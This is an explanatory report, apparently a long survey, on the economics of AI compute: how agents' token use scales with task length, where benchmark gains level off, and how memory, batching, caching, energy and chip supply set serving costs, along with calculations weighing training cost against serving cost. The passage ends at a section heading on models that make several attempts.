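Agents can use far more tokens than a model that answers a question directly. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that, across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve a task rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. No model AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. On AISI's narrower cybersecurity tasks, agents solved about 8% only in runs of more than 10 million tokens.

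A limit on tokens therefore rules out the longest tasks first. AISI estimated the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time, known as the 80% time horizon. For the best models on cybersecurity tasks, it rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The budget grew 20-fold and the horizon 7-fold, so the tokens allowed per hour of horizon nearly tripled. Progress also looked faster with the larger budget, where the trend in the horizon over the past year of releases was about 60% steeper.

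In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord asked whether agents were becoming more expensive per hour of human work. He used METR's chart of how each agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, grows with the money it may spend on a task. Dividing the spending by the horizon gives an hourly cost, which Ord compared with $120 an hour for a software engineer.

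At their cheapest points, the agents cost between 40 cents an hour (Grok 4) and $40 an hour (o3). They cost much more near their longest horizons. Grok 4 rose to $13 an hour, and GPT-5 rose from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half the time. Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, so Ord suspects that higher spending explains part of the rapid growth in the horizons METR measures.

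These figures are probably too high. METR estimated OpenAI's prices from those of o1, an expensive model. Ord also divides the most an agent may spend on any task by the agent's horizon, but the agent spends less than that limit on most tasks. The longest horizons depend partly on occasional successes at much longer tasks, which need a high limit. AISI's comparison avoids this problem by counting only the cheapest successful run on each task. If tokens rise in proportion to human time, the cost per hour of work stays about the same as tasks get longer. AISI's count ignores failed runs, so it gives a minimum. A buyer who also has to pay for failures would face a cost somewhere between the two estimates.

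### Where the curve flattens

On most benchmarks with long tasks, the score rises by about the same amount each time run-time compute grows tenfold. AISI's comparison with human time suggests why. If a benchmark has as many tasks that need 100,000 tokens as tasks that need a million or ten million, each tenfold increase in the budget brings another group of the same size within reach. The curve flattens when more tokens would not help the model solve any of the remaining tasks.

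McFadyen and colleagues increased the budgets well beyond those that evaluators usually allow. The last column of this table, calculated from their averages, puts the benchmarks on a common scale:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
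| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, rose little only because the tested budget was barely larger than the usual one. All six models were still improving when they reached the token limit. On SWE-Bench Pro, scores had nearly stopped rising, and on HealthBench they were flat from the start. The averages don't show the large differences between models. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off before the newer ones did.

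Scores on HealthBench levelled off after very few tokens, possibly because the answers depend on what a model already knows. McFadyen and colleagues also name the grading model and their own harness as possible causes. On most of the benchmarks, models without a checker usually stopped because they began repeating themselves, long before they ran out of tokens. A harness that pushed them to try something new might have changed where scores levelled off.

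Tests of models that read images give more direct evidence that some questions barely respond to scale. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 such models, of 1 to 72 billion parameters, on high-resolution images. They varied the number of tokens that represented each image, so more run-time compute meant a more detailed view, not longer reasoning. Their formula is Chinchilla's, with the share of wrong answers in place of loss and image tokens in place of training tokens. In about 31% of the pairings of a question with a series of models, accuracy averaged below 20% over all sizes and resolutions. Going from the least compute to the most raised the probability of the right answer by only 0.014 in those pairings, compared with 0.239 in the half of the pairings that did respond.

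With a fixed compute budget, InternVL models did best with more parameters, while QwenVL models did best with more image tokens. A developer therefore cannot assume that a good balance for one model design will suit another.

### Run-time compute in exchange for training compute

Ord collects three rules of thumb for how much of one kind of compute replaces another. A hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, about the step from one GPT generation to the next, brings about the same gain as a thousandfold increase in run-time compute, an estimate from earlier work by Andy Jones and by Epoch AI. A hundredfold increase in run-time compute matches a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, because the training line on OpenAI's o1 chart was half as steep as the run-time line. Together, these imply that a developer would need a million times as much reinforcement learning compute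 to match the gain from one GPT generation.

Ten times the pretraining compute would match about 32 times the run-time compute (the square root of 1,000). Under the Chinchilla scaling rule, a developer with ten times the training compute would build a model with about 3.2 times as many parameters, which would need about 3.2 times as much arithmetic per token. A user could get the same improvement by paying about 3 times as much per answer for the larger model or about 32 times as much for longer reasoning with the smaller one. The larger model costs more to train, so which option is cheaper overall depends on how many answers people want.

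Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute for each improvement, but scaling it up added little to total training compute at first because developers had used so little of it. In Ord's illustration, increasing it tenfold from 1% of pretraining compute raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once reinforcement learning equals pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. In October 2025, Ord expected gains that took so little extra compute to end soon, leaving run-time compute as the main way to improve models. Pretraining progress had stalled by then, but OpenAI's loss record shows that it sped up again in 2026, so developers still had another way to improve models.

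Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of Ord's argument but gives little weight to the 10,000-fold figure, because Ord read the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers. Epoch AI also points to an experiment in which one reinforcement learning method improved scores more than twice as steeply as another, so a ratio based on o1 and o3 may be out of date. Epoch AI agrees that more run-time compute is often the more efficient choice for a task that a model can already do. But reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks that they could not do before with any amount of run-time compute, and no such ratio exists for those tasks.

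On all six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed task by task, newer models solved tasks that older ones had not, and on four of the six they also used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. The older models had budgets of millions of tokens, so on many of the tasks they failed, more run-time compute had not made up for weaker training. On HealthBench, extra tokens added almost nothing, so it looks impossible for a weaker model to match a better one by using more of them. Ord's thousandfold figure is therefore a rough guide for problems that reward long reasoning, such as mathematics, and a poor guide elsewhere.

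### Who can pay for the best score

Ordinary customers never had access to the o3 preview that earned the top score. OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released in April 2025 differed from the version ARC Prize had tested. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that on ARC-AGI-1 the released model scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it left many puzzles unfinished, so ARC Prize kept those results off its leaderboard.

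When a model can use a very large budget, two people with access to it may get very different performance depending on how much they spend. On AISI's simulated cyberattacks, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59% and required money but no technical skill. A safety test with a small budget can therefore miss what a well-funded attacker could do. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, expects heavy run-time spending to make open-weight models somewhat less important, because each user still has to supply the compute for every answer.

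Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability drops five- to tenfold a year. In its example, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million in December, at about a third of the cost. At the fastest rate, a task that only a $50,000 run could complete would cost $500 two years later. Prices fell even faster on the puzzles that cost the o3 preview $4,560 each, where Claude Opus 4.8 scored slightly higher in 2026 for 67 cents each. But Epoch AI warns that benchmarks overstate the ability of cheap models distilled from larger ones, which tend to be less dependable in other work.

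## Measurements of the hardware, memory and energy needed to serve a model

Users pay for more tokens when they ask for longer reasoning, and the cost of each token depends on the machines that produce it. That cost includes memory as well as arithmetic. The machines need enough memory to hold the whole model, even for a single user, and the speed of that memory limits how fast the model can generate text.

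### From prompt to answer

A model answers in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens at once. At each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for each token, a key and a value. When it processes later tokens, the model uses the keys to determine which earlier tokens are relevant and the values to draw on the information in them. The chips store these lists in memory, in the KV cache. Without it, they would have to process the whole conversation again for every new token.

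In the second stage, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips read the parameters and the KV cache from memory, calculate the probabilities, select a token and add its key and value to the cache. An answer of 1,000 tokens repeats these steps about 1,000 times.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works out how long each stage takes for Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active. It assumes a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips working as one machine, parameters stored in 4 bits, prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. With 400 users, the formulas give these times:

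| Stage | Time for arithmetic | Time to move data to and from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 400 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Decode | 200 milliseconds | 1,070 milliseconds |

During prefill, the rack reads the parameters once and uses them on 3.2 million prompt tokens, so arithmetic takes nearly all the time. During decode, it reads all the parameters again for each token it writes for each user, so the chips spend most of their time waiting for memory.

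### Memory sets the minimum number of chips

AI chips keep the parameters and the KV cache in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor. At 8 bits, each parameter takes up one byte, so Kimi K2.6 needs 1,000 gigabytes (GB). At 4 bits it needs 500 GB. Dividing by the memory of one chip gives the number of chips needed before anyone sends a message:

| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed at 8 bits | Chips needed at 4 bits |
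|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 13 | 7 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 8 | 4 |
| GB200 | 186 GB | 6 | 3 |
| GB300 | 288 GB | 4 | 2 |

Servers usually have eight chips. At 8 bits per parameter, the model needs two H100 servers or one H200 server, and at 4 bits it fits on one H100 server. The chips must hold all the parameters even though the mixture-of-experts design uses only 32 billion for each token, because the next token may need different ones.

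The memory left over limits how many conversations the machine can hold. Epoch AI's figure of 280 megabytes for an 8,000-token conversation works out at 35 kilobytes per token. On one server with eight H200s (1,128 GB), the remaining memory has room for this many conversations:

| Length of each conversation | Memory per conversation | Conversations, model at 8 bits | Conversations, model at 4 bits |
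|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 0.28 GB | 460 | 2,200 |
| 25,000 tokens | 0.9 GB | 150 | 720 |
| 128,000 tokens | 4.5 GB | 28 | 140 |
| 256,000 tokens | 9.0 GB | 14 | 70 |

Kimi K2.6 accepts conversations of up to 256,000 tokens. Storing the model in 4 bits instead of 8 leaves 628 GB free instead of 128 GB, which makes room for about five times as many conversations. These figures are upper limits, since the serving software also needs some memory, and a server with room for 2,200 conversations may not answer them all at an acceptable speed.

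Newer open-weight models are larger. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes (TB) even at 4 bits each. That is nearly all the memory in a server of eight B200s, the version of Nvidia's chip sold in ordinary servers. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that the model does not fit on one such server, so an operator has to split it across several. An Nvidia investor writing in the newsletter Forward Future expects the next frontier models to have 10 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, those parameters would take up 20 TB, about as much memory as a rack of 72 GB300s has.

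### Memory speed sets the pace

The maximum speed for a single user is the rate at which the chips can read memory divided by the amount of data they must read for each token. In an example from *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, eight B200 chips can read 64 TB a second. (InferenceX is the firm's public benchmark of serving speed.) At 4 bits per parameter, the 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5 needs about 21 GB of active parameters per token, so the limit is about 3,000 tokens per second.

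No GPU comes close to that limit. The fastest result that SemiAnalysis had recorded with conventional software and 8,000-token prompts was 181 tokens per second, on GB300 chips. Most of the gap comes from the small delays of launching thousands of separate programs on the chips and synchronising them. Newer software called TileRT keeps one program running throughout and reached 340 tokens per second on eight B200s, but it can serve only one request at a time. Each new generation of chips reads memory two to three times faster, but the delay before a read begins has not improved, so hardware upgrades alone will not close the gap.

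### Why sharing chips cuts the cost

Serving one user at a time wastes most of what the chips can do, so providers group requests into batches that share each read of the parameters. They also overlap the two stages, so that the chips do the arithmetic for new prompts while they wait for memory during decode. The time for a batch is then roughly the total arithmetic time or the total memory time, whichever is longer. Epoch AI puts these, in milliseconds, at:

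arithmetic time = 1.5 × users

memory time = 869 + 0.5 × users

The 869 milliseconds is the time needed to read the parameters 1,000 times, and every user in the batch shares it. SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 chip costs a very large cloud company $1.86 an hour to own and run, or about $134 an hour for the rack. Together these give the cost at different batch sizes:

| Users in the batch | Time per batch | Output tokens per second | Cost per million output tokens |
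|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | $0.34 |
| 300 | 1.02 seconds | 294,000 | $0.13 |
| 870 | 1.31 seconds | 667,000 | $0.06 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 seconds | 667,000 | $0.06 |

Up to about 870 users in a batch, each additional user lowers the cost per token. Beyond that, the speed of arithmetic is the limit, so larger batches slow the replies without lowering the cost further. Longer prompts reduce this threshold, to about 130 users for prompts of 25,000 tokens.

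These figures are for chips running at their advertised speeds. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 InferenceX tests of Kimi K2.5, a model with the same design, and found that the chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. It cut its estimate for a full rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. The formulas are also inaccurate for batches of fewer than about 100 users, because the chips can skip the parameters that no token in the batch needs.

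Fast replies cost more because they require small batches. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed from about 25 to 260 tokens per second per user cut each chip's output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. A chip costs the same per hour either way, so each token cost about 30 times as much. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* shows a similar pattern on GB300 chips, where a million tokens cost $0.14 at 167 tokens per second per user and $0.67 at 240. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares several chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at 200 tokens per second. With short prompts, a million tokens cost from $1.41 on B300 chips to $5.92 on GB200s, and AMD's MI355X could not reach that speed. None of the chips tested could reach it with the long prompts that coding agents send.

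Many providers now use separate machines for prefill and decode, because arithmetic limits prefill and memory limits decode. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that agents will lead to more specialised hardware, because different kinds of agent need very different balances of arithmetic, memory speed and memory size. Nvidia has designed the Rubin CPX chip for this kind of specialised work.

### Why low traffic is expensive

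An organisation with few users cannot fill a batch, but it still needs enough chips to hold the model. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost on GB300 chips at $0.009 per million tokens with about 530 requests at once, $0.028 with about 172, and $0.179 with only one. Serving a single request therefore costs about 20 times as much per token as serving 530, although part of the extra cost pays for faster replies.

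That comparison assumes the machine is always busy, and a small organisation's machine may be idle for most of the day. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI*, an unfinished draft by staff at Hugging Face, puts the rent of a cloud server able to hold Kimi K2 at 8 bits at $40 an hour, or $960 a day. The cost per token then depends on how much the organisation uses it:

| Tokens processed per day | Cost per million tokens |
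|---|---|
| 1 million | $960 |
| 10 million | $96 |
| 100 million | $9.60 |
| 1 billion | $0.96 |

For comparison, the draft lists a hosting company's price for the same model as $0.60 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. A billion tokens a day is a lot for a small office, but heavy users of agents can reach it. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, an average of about 24 million per person per day. At that rate, about 40 people would use a billion tokens a day, mostly during working hours, when they would all need the server at once.

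### What the main techniques save

A mixture-of-experts model needs less arithmetic because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6 uses about a thirtieth of them, so it needs about a thirtieth of the arithmetic of an ordinary model of the same size, leaving attention aside. For a single user, it also reads less from memory. An ordinary model with a trillion parameters would have to read 500 GB for each token, which would limit a B200 server to 128 tokens per second. Kimi K2.6 reads 16 GB, so its limit is 4,000 tokens per second. Most of the saving in memory traffic disappears in a large batch, because the users' tokens together need almost all of the parameters.

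An ordinary model with a trillion parameters would probably be more accurate than Kimi K2.6, but it would take about 30 times as much compute to train on the same text. At equal training compute, mixture of experts does better, with the twofold advantage that Gundlach and colleagues found in small experiments.

Quantising a model's parameters from 8 bits to 4 halves both the space they take up and the time needed to read them. In the InferenceX tests of GLM-5 with 1,000-token prompts, the fastest conventional result at 4 bits was 256 tokens per second for each user, compared with 136 at 8 bits. The loss of accuracy depends on the method. In 2024, Eldar Kurtic and colleagues ran more than 500,000 tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 models and found no meaningful loss with 8-bit floating-point numbers and a loss of 1–3% with 8-bit integers. Storing only the parameters in 4 bits did about as well as 8-bit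 integers. Developers release some newer models, including Kimi K2.6, in 4-bit form, so the published benchmark scores already include any loss.

Faster attention methods reduce the work that grows with the length of a conversation. Kimi K2.6 uses multi-head latent attention, which stores a compressed version of each token's key and value. Epoch AI estimates that this multiplies the arithmetic for attention during decode by three to four, but memory is the bottleneck at that stage, so the smaller cache is worth the extra arithmetic. Quilici and colleagues describe how Qwen3.5 instead replaces ordinary attention in some layers with a method whose memory use does not grow with the conversation.

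In a third approach, sparse attention, each token attends to only the most relevant earlier tokens. DeepSeek tested the effect on accuracy in 2025 by training two models in nearly the same way, one of them with sparse attention. Both scored 85.0% on MMLU-Pro. On the GPQA science questions, the sparse model scored 79.9% and the other scored 80.7%, a difference too small to matter to most users.

Speculative decoding uses a small draft model, or an extra module in the main model, to guess several tokens ahead. The main model then checks all the guesses in one pass and keeps only those that match its own choices, so accuracy does not suffer. Each accepted guess saves one full read of the parameters. Epoch AI estimates that good implementations triple decode speed. They do not speed up prefill, so the overall speedup is 1.6 to 2 times. The technique helps only when memory is the bottleneck, since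 checking guesses takes extra arithmetic.

### Why agents depend on the cache

An agent sends its whole conversation back to the model at every step, including its instructions, the files it has read and the results of its earlier actions. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents accounted for 7.3 trillion tokens and people for 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers. Most of the agents' tokens were text that the model had already processed.

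Quilici and colleagues built an agent test for InferenceX from 393 recorded sessions in which SemiAnalysis staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In their runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, half of all requests had at least 88,000 input tokens, and one in ten had more than 272,000. The typical output was 413 tokens. If the provider keeps the KV cache between steps, the chips have to process only the new part of each request. SemiAnalysis calculates that a perfect cache could supply 99.2% of the input in a typical request.

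Real systems fall short because the cache needs a lot of memory. With 384 agent sessions running at once, a server of eight B300 chips read 91% of the input from cache in its high-bandwidth memory. A B200 server running about half as many sessions read 73% from there and nearly another 20% from ordinary memory, which is slower. The B300 server has only 50% more memory than the B200 server, but it held about twice as much cache (43 million tokens against 22 million). This is because DeepSeek V4 Pro's parameters take up about 0.8 TB at 4 bits on either server, which leaves roughly 1.4 TB for the cache on the B300 server and 0.7 TB on the B200 server.

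The software must also send each session back to the chips that hold its cache. In one test with the model MiniMax M3, each group of chips kept its own part of the cache, and the software often sent sessions to the wrong group. Only 28.8% of the input came from the cache, although 96% could have, and the chips reprocessed conversations of up to 300,000 tokens from the beginning.

### Public measurements of serving cost

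InferenceX covers many models, chips and serving programs, and anyone can inspect its data. SemiAnalysis converts speed into cost using its own estimates of the cost of owning and running chips, such as $2.31 an hour for a GB300. These estimates suit a very large cloud company that keeps its chips in heavy use. They exclude the provider's profit, the cost of engineers to run the service and the cost of idle chips when demand is low. The benchmark measures only the speed and cost of serving agents, according to SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference*, so it cannot show which model finishes more tasks.

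Software alone can change the results within weeks. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* compares the cost of serving agents at 100 tokens per second with results from 30 to 60 days earlier on the same chips:

| Model | Chip | Cost per million tokens | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | B300 | $0.007 | −72% |
| Qwen3.5 (397 billion parameters) | B200 | $0.007 | −44% |
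| GLM-5.2/5.3 (744 billion parameters) | B200 | $0.029 | −53% |
| GLM-5.2/5.3 (744 billion parameters) | B300 | $0.030 | −21% |
| GLM-5.2/5.3 (744 billion parameters) | MI355X | $0.028 | +7% |

These costs are low partly because the token total includes cached input tokens. Serving Qwen3.5 on a B200 with fresh prompts of 8,000 tokens costs $0.044 per million tokens, about six times the cost in the agent test.

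MLPerf, an industry benchmark with audited results, shows similar software gains. According to Forward Future, the same rack of GB300 chips produced 2.7 times as many tokens per second in version 6.0 of the test, released in 2026, as in the previous round. Entrants tune their systems for the test, so an ordinary operator should expect less.

Benchmarks run at a constant load, while a real service has busy and quiet hours. DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of its service in late February 2025, when its V3 and R1 models ran on an average of about 227 servers with eight H800 chips each. They processed 608 billion input tokens, 56% of which came from the cache, and produced 168 billion output tokens, at 20 to 22 tokens per second for each user. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which made the day's cost $87,072, or about 11 cents per million input and output tokens combined.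 The figure covers only the chips serving users, not training, research or staff. The average server handled 3.4 billion tokens a day, far more than a small organisation would send.

### Energy per answer

In August 2025, Google reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity, roughly what a microwave oven uses in one second. The figure includes the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory around them, idle machines kept ready for busy periods, and the cooling of the data centre, but not training, the user's device or the internet connection. Counting only the active AI chips gives 0.10 Wh, so estimates based on chips alone can be far too low. The median prompt is short, so the figure is a poor guide to the energy used by long tasks. Google also said that energy per prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year.

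Longer answers take much more energy. Researchers at Microsoft estimated in 2025 that a typical query to a model with more than 200 billion parameters takes 0.34 Wh, and that a query with 15 times as many tokens takes 4.32 Wh. They calculated these figures from chip performance and did not measure energy use directly.

Longer prompts also take more energy to answer. Forward Future puts the power draw of a 72-chip rack at around 120 kilowatts. At Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000 tokens per second for the rack, a 1,000-token answer to an 8,000-token prompt takes about 0.08 Wh. With a 128,000-token prompt, Epoch AI's worldwide estimate implies about 10,000 tokens per second for each rack, so the same answer takes about 3 Wh without a cache. An agent making a hundred such requests would use about 300 Wh without a cache and far less with one. These calculations leave out cooling and assume that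 the rack is always full.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of serving. At an illustrative price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a rack drawing 120 kilowatts uses about $10 of electricity an hour, compared with about $166 for owning and running 72 GB300 chips. But data centres have limited power, so operators also compare chips by the work they do per megawatt. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and hardware, replays recorded coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed. In its first results, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200 and GB300, served far more agents per megawatt than the older H100 generation. The firm's *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* states that the test measures the power drawn by the AI chips, so the results leave out much of what Google's figure includes.

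Nvidia reports far larger gains for its next generation of chips. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) describes the company's own tests of Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell, on recorded coding tasks. Vera Rubin produced up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the GB300, at a cost per token up to 35 times lower. These are best-case figures from the company that sells the chips. SemiAnalysis says that Nvidia has agreed to submit Vera Rubin results to InferenceX, where outsiders will be able to check them.

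### Memory supply

Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024. The plausible range is 60–67% if only the cost of memory is uncertain, and 54–73% if every component's cost is wrong in the direction that shifts memory's share most. The processor accounts for about 13%. The estimate covers chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and is based on financial disclosures, supplier filings and analysts' reports. It leaves out networking, ordinary processors, cooling, power supply and buildings.

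Those four companies took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by value. Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, an analysis for the think tank CSIS, finds that AI demand is also causing memory shortages in other industries.

Epoch AI estimates that the combined memory speed of all the AI chips shipped grows 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year. It counts chips when they ship, though some wait months for a data centre. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the amount of agent work the world's chips can do grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their total arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. Li's measure also accounts for the chips' memory and the connections between them, so arithmetic speed alone understates how quickly the capacity to serve agents is growing.

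Demand for tokens may be growing faster than the capacity to produce them. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion output tokens per second from a model like Kimi K2.6 with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. It estimated that this capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens processed, both at Google and across all providers, was growing about 10-fold. The comparison is rough, because many of those tokens are processed by much smaller models, and cheaper models create new demand.

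Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at the same time. To get this range, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, took projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many GB300-equivalent chips that memory could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run. Running day and night, the agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro, at least 11 times the frontier-model estimate.

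The estimate for frontier models is less certain because developers do not publish the models' sizes. It also measures hours worked but not the quality of the work. Data centres may not be ready when the chips arrive. Most importantly, the estimate is based on every chip running agents, although developers also need chips for training and research. In a separate revenue estimate, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the compute serves paying customers, which would reduce the range to between 7 million and 34 million agents.

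## Calculations that weigh training cost against serving cost

A developer fixes a model's size before training, and that size affects the cost of every token the model processes. A smaller model is cheaper to serve, but it needs more training to match a larger one. The extra training is worthwhile if people will use the model enough. Epoch AI noted in 2023 that a model's lifetime serving compute often greatly exceeds its training compute, because the same model answers so many requests.

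### Minimising the lifetime total

The Chinchilla experiments fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, reversed the problem. They fixed the loss and looked for the cheapest way to train and serve a model that reaches it. With 6 FLOP per parameter for each training token and 2 for each served token, the total is:

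total compute = 6 × N × D + 2 × N × Q = 2 × N × (3D + Q)

Under the loss formula, a smaller model needs more training tokens to reach the same loss. If the model will process few input and output tokens over its lifetime, the cost of the extra training tokens cancels the saving from its smaller size, and Chinchilla's balanced split between parameters and training tokens is close to the cheapest. As the number of tokens it will process grows, a smaller model saves more on serving than the extra training tokens add to the cost of training.

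When a model will serve any tokens, no algebraic formula gives the best size, so Sardana and colleagues found it numerically. To match a balanced 7-billion-parameter model that will serve 100 billion tokens, a developer uses the least total compute by training a 6-billion-parameter model on 18% more data. To match a balanced 30-billion-parameter model that will serve 10 trillion tokens, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which cuts total compute by 28%.

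### A 35-billion-parameter model against one of 70 billion

Sardana and colleagues used Chinchilla's original constants, but the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues are more reliable. Under the corrected constants, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a reducible loss of 0.1567, the sum of a size penalty of 0.0815 and a data penalty of 0.0752. Halving the parameters raises the size penalty to 0.1037. To keep the same loss, the data penalty must fall to 0.0530, which takes 3.65 trillion training tokens.

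The smaller model has half the parameters and 2.6 times the training tokens, so it takes 30% more training compute, an extra 1.78 × 10²³ FLOP. At the illustrative rates used earlier, the extra compute costs about $330,000. Each served token takes 70 billion FLOP instead of 140 billion, so the two models break even on total compute after 2.54 trillion served tokens.

The same steps give the cost of matching the 70-billion-parameter model at other sizes. The last column shows the lifetime demand at which each size is the cheapest choice, because shrinking the model further would add as much to training as it saved on serving:

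| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (70 billion = 1) | Break-even against 70 billion (tokens served) | Cheapest size at a demand of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.00 | – | 0.1 trillion |
| 50 billion | 2.1 trillion | 1.06 | 0.9 trillion | 2.1 trillion |
| 35 billion | 3.65 trillion | 1.30 | 2.5 trillion | 9.4 trillion |
| 20 billion | 16 trillion | 3.3 | 14 trillion | 140 trillion |
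| 15 billion | 76 trillion | 11.7 | 57 trillion | 1,500 trillion |

At a demand of 9.4 trillion tokens, the 35-billion-parameter model uses 25% less compute over its lifetime than the larger one. Much smaller models become impractical, since the 15-billion-parameter model would need twice as much training text as Qwen3-8B's developers used. Below about 10.7 billion parameters, the size penalty alone exceeds the larger model's reducible loss, so no amount of training text would let the smaller model match the larger model.

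Large providers now serve 2.54 trillion tokens very quickly. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that traffic through Google's programming interface reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, up 40% in three months. According to Fortune (2026), Google processed 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products in May, up from 480 trillion a year earlier. The table compares these volumes with some smaller ones:

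| Provider or user | Volume | Time to reach 2.54 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Google, all products, May 2026 | 3.2 quadrillion a month | 35 minutes |
| Google, programming interface, October 2026 | 32 billion a minute | 80 minutes |
| DeepSeek, February 2025 | 776 billion a day | 3 days |
| OpenAI, early 2024 | 100 billion a day | 25 days |
| An organisation that uses a billion tokens a day | 1 billion a day | 7 years |

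These volumes cover many models and include cached tokens, which take little computation. But a model with only 1% of the traffic through Google's interface would still break even in less than six days.

Counting FLOP also understates the saving when chips run less efficiently in serving than in training. Sardana and colleagues also ran the calculation assuming 50% utilisation for training and for reading prompts, but only 1% for writing answers. With their typical request of 70 input and 215 output tokens, a served token costs about 38 times as much per FLOP as a training token on the same chips. The break-even point in the example then falls to about 67 billion tokens, which the organisation in the table's last row would reach in about two months. Providers that serve large batches achieve much higher utilisation than 1%, so the earlier, higher break-even point suits them better.

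### Very long training runs

The original Chinchilla runs used at most about 100 training tokens per parameter, but calculations that include serving cost can put the best ratio in the thousands. Sardana and colleagues therefore trained 47 models, from 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter. Only the smallest model went beyond 1,000. Loss kept falling across the whole range, and average accuracy on a collection of language, knowledge and reasoning tests rose as loss fell.

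However, the formula overestimated how much loss would fall with longer training when the team fitted it only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. Fitted to all 47 runs, it predicts that the 35-billion-parameter model would need roughly 6 trillion training tokens to match the larger one. That would take more than twice the larger model's training compute and move the break-even point to roughly 10 trillion served tokens. Google's interface would still handle that many in about five hours, but a small provider might never do so.

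*Skaling* identifies a likely cause. In experiments, increasing model size and data together lowered the loss by more than Chinchilla's formula predicts, and the formula's errors grow to several percent of the loss where size and data are most unbalanced. Errors that large matter a lot when a developer tries to match the losses of two models exactly, because ten times the compute lowers the loss of a model like Chinchilla by only about 3%.

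Some researchers had argued that a model smaller than about 30% of the balanced model's size could never catch up, however much it was trained. Sardana and colleagues found no evidence of such a limit. But a small model's loss can keep falling without ever reaching the larger model's, and Chinchilla's formula implies a limit at about 15% of the larger model's size in the example.

### Models that make several attempts

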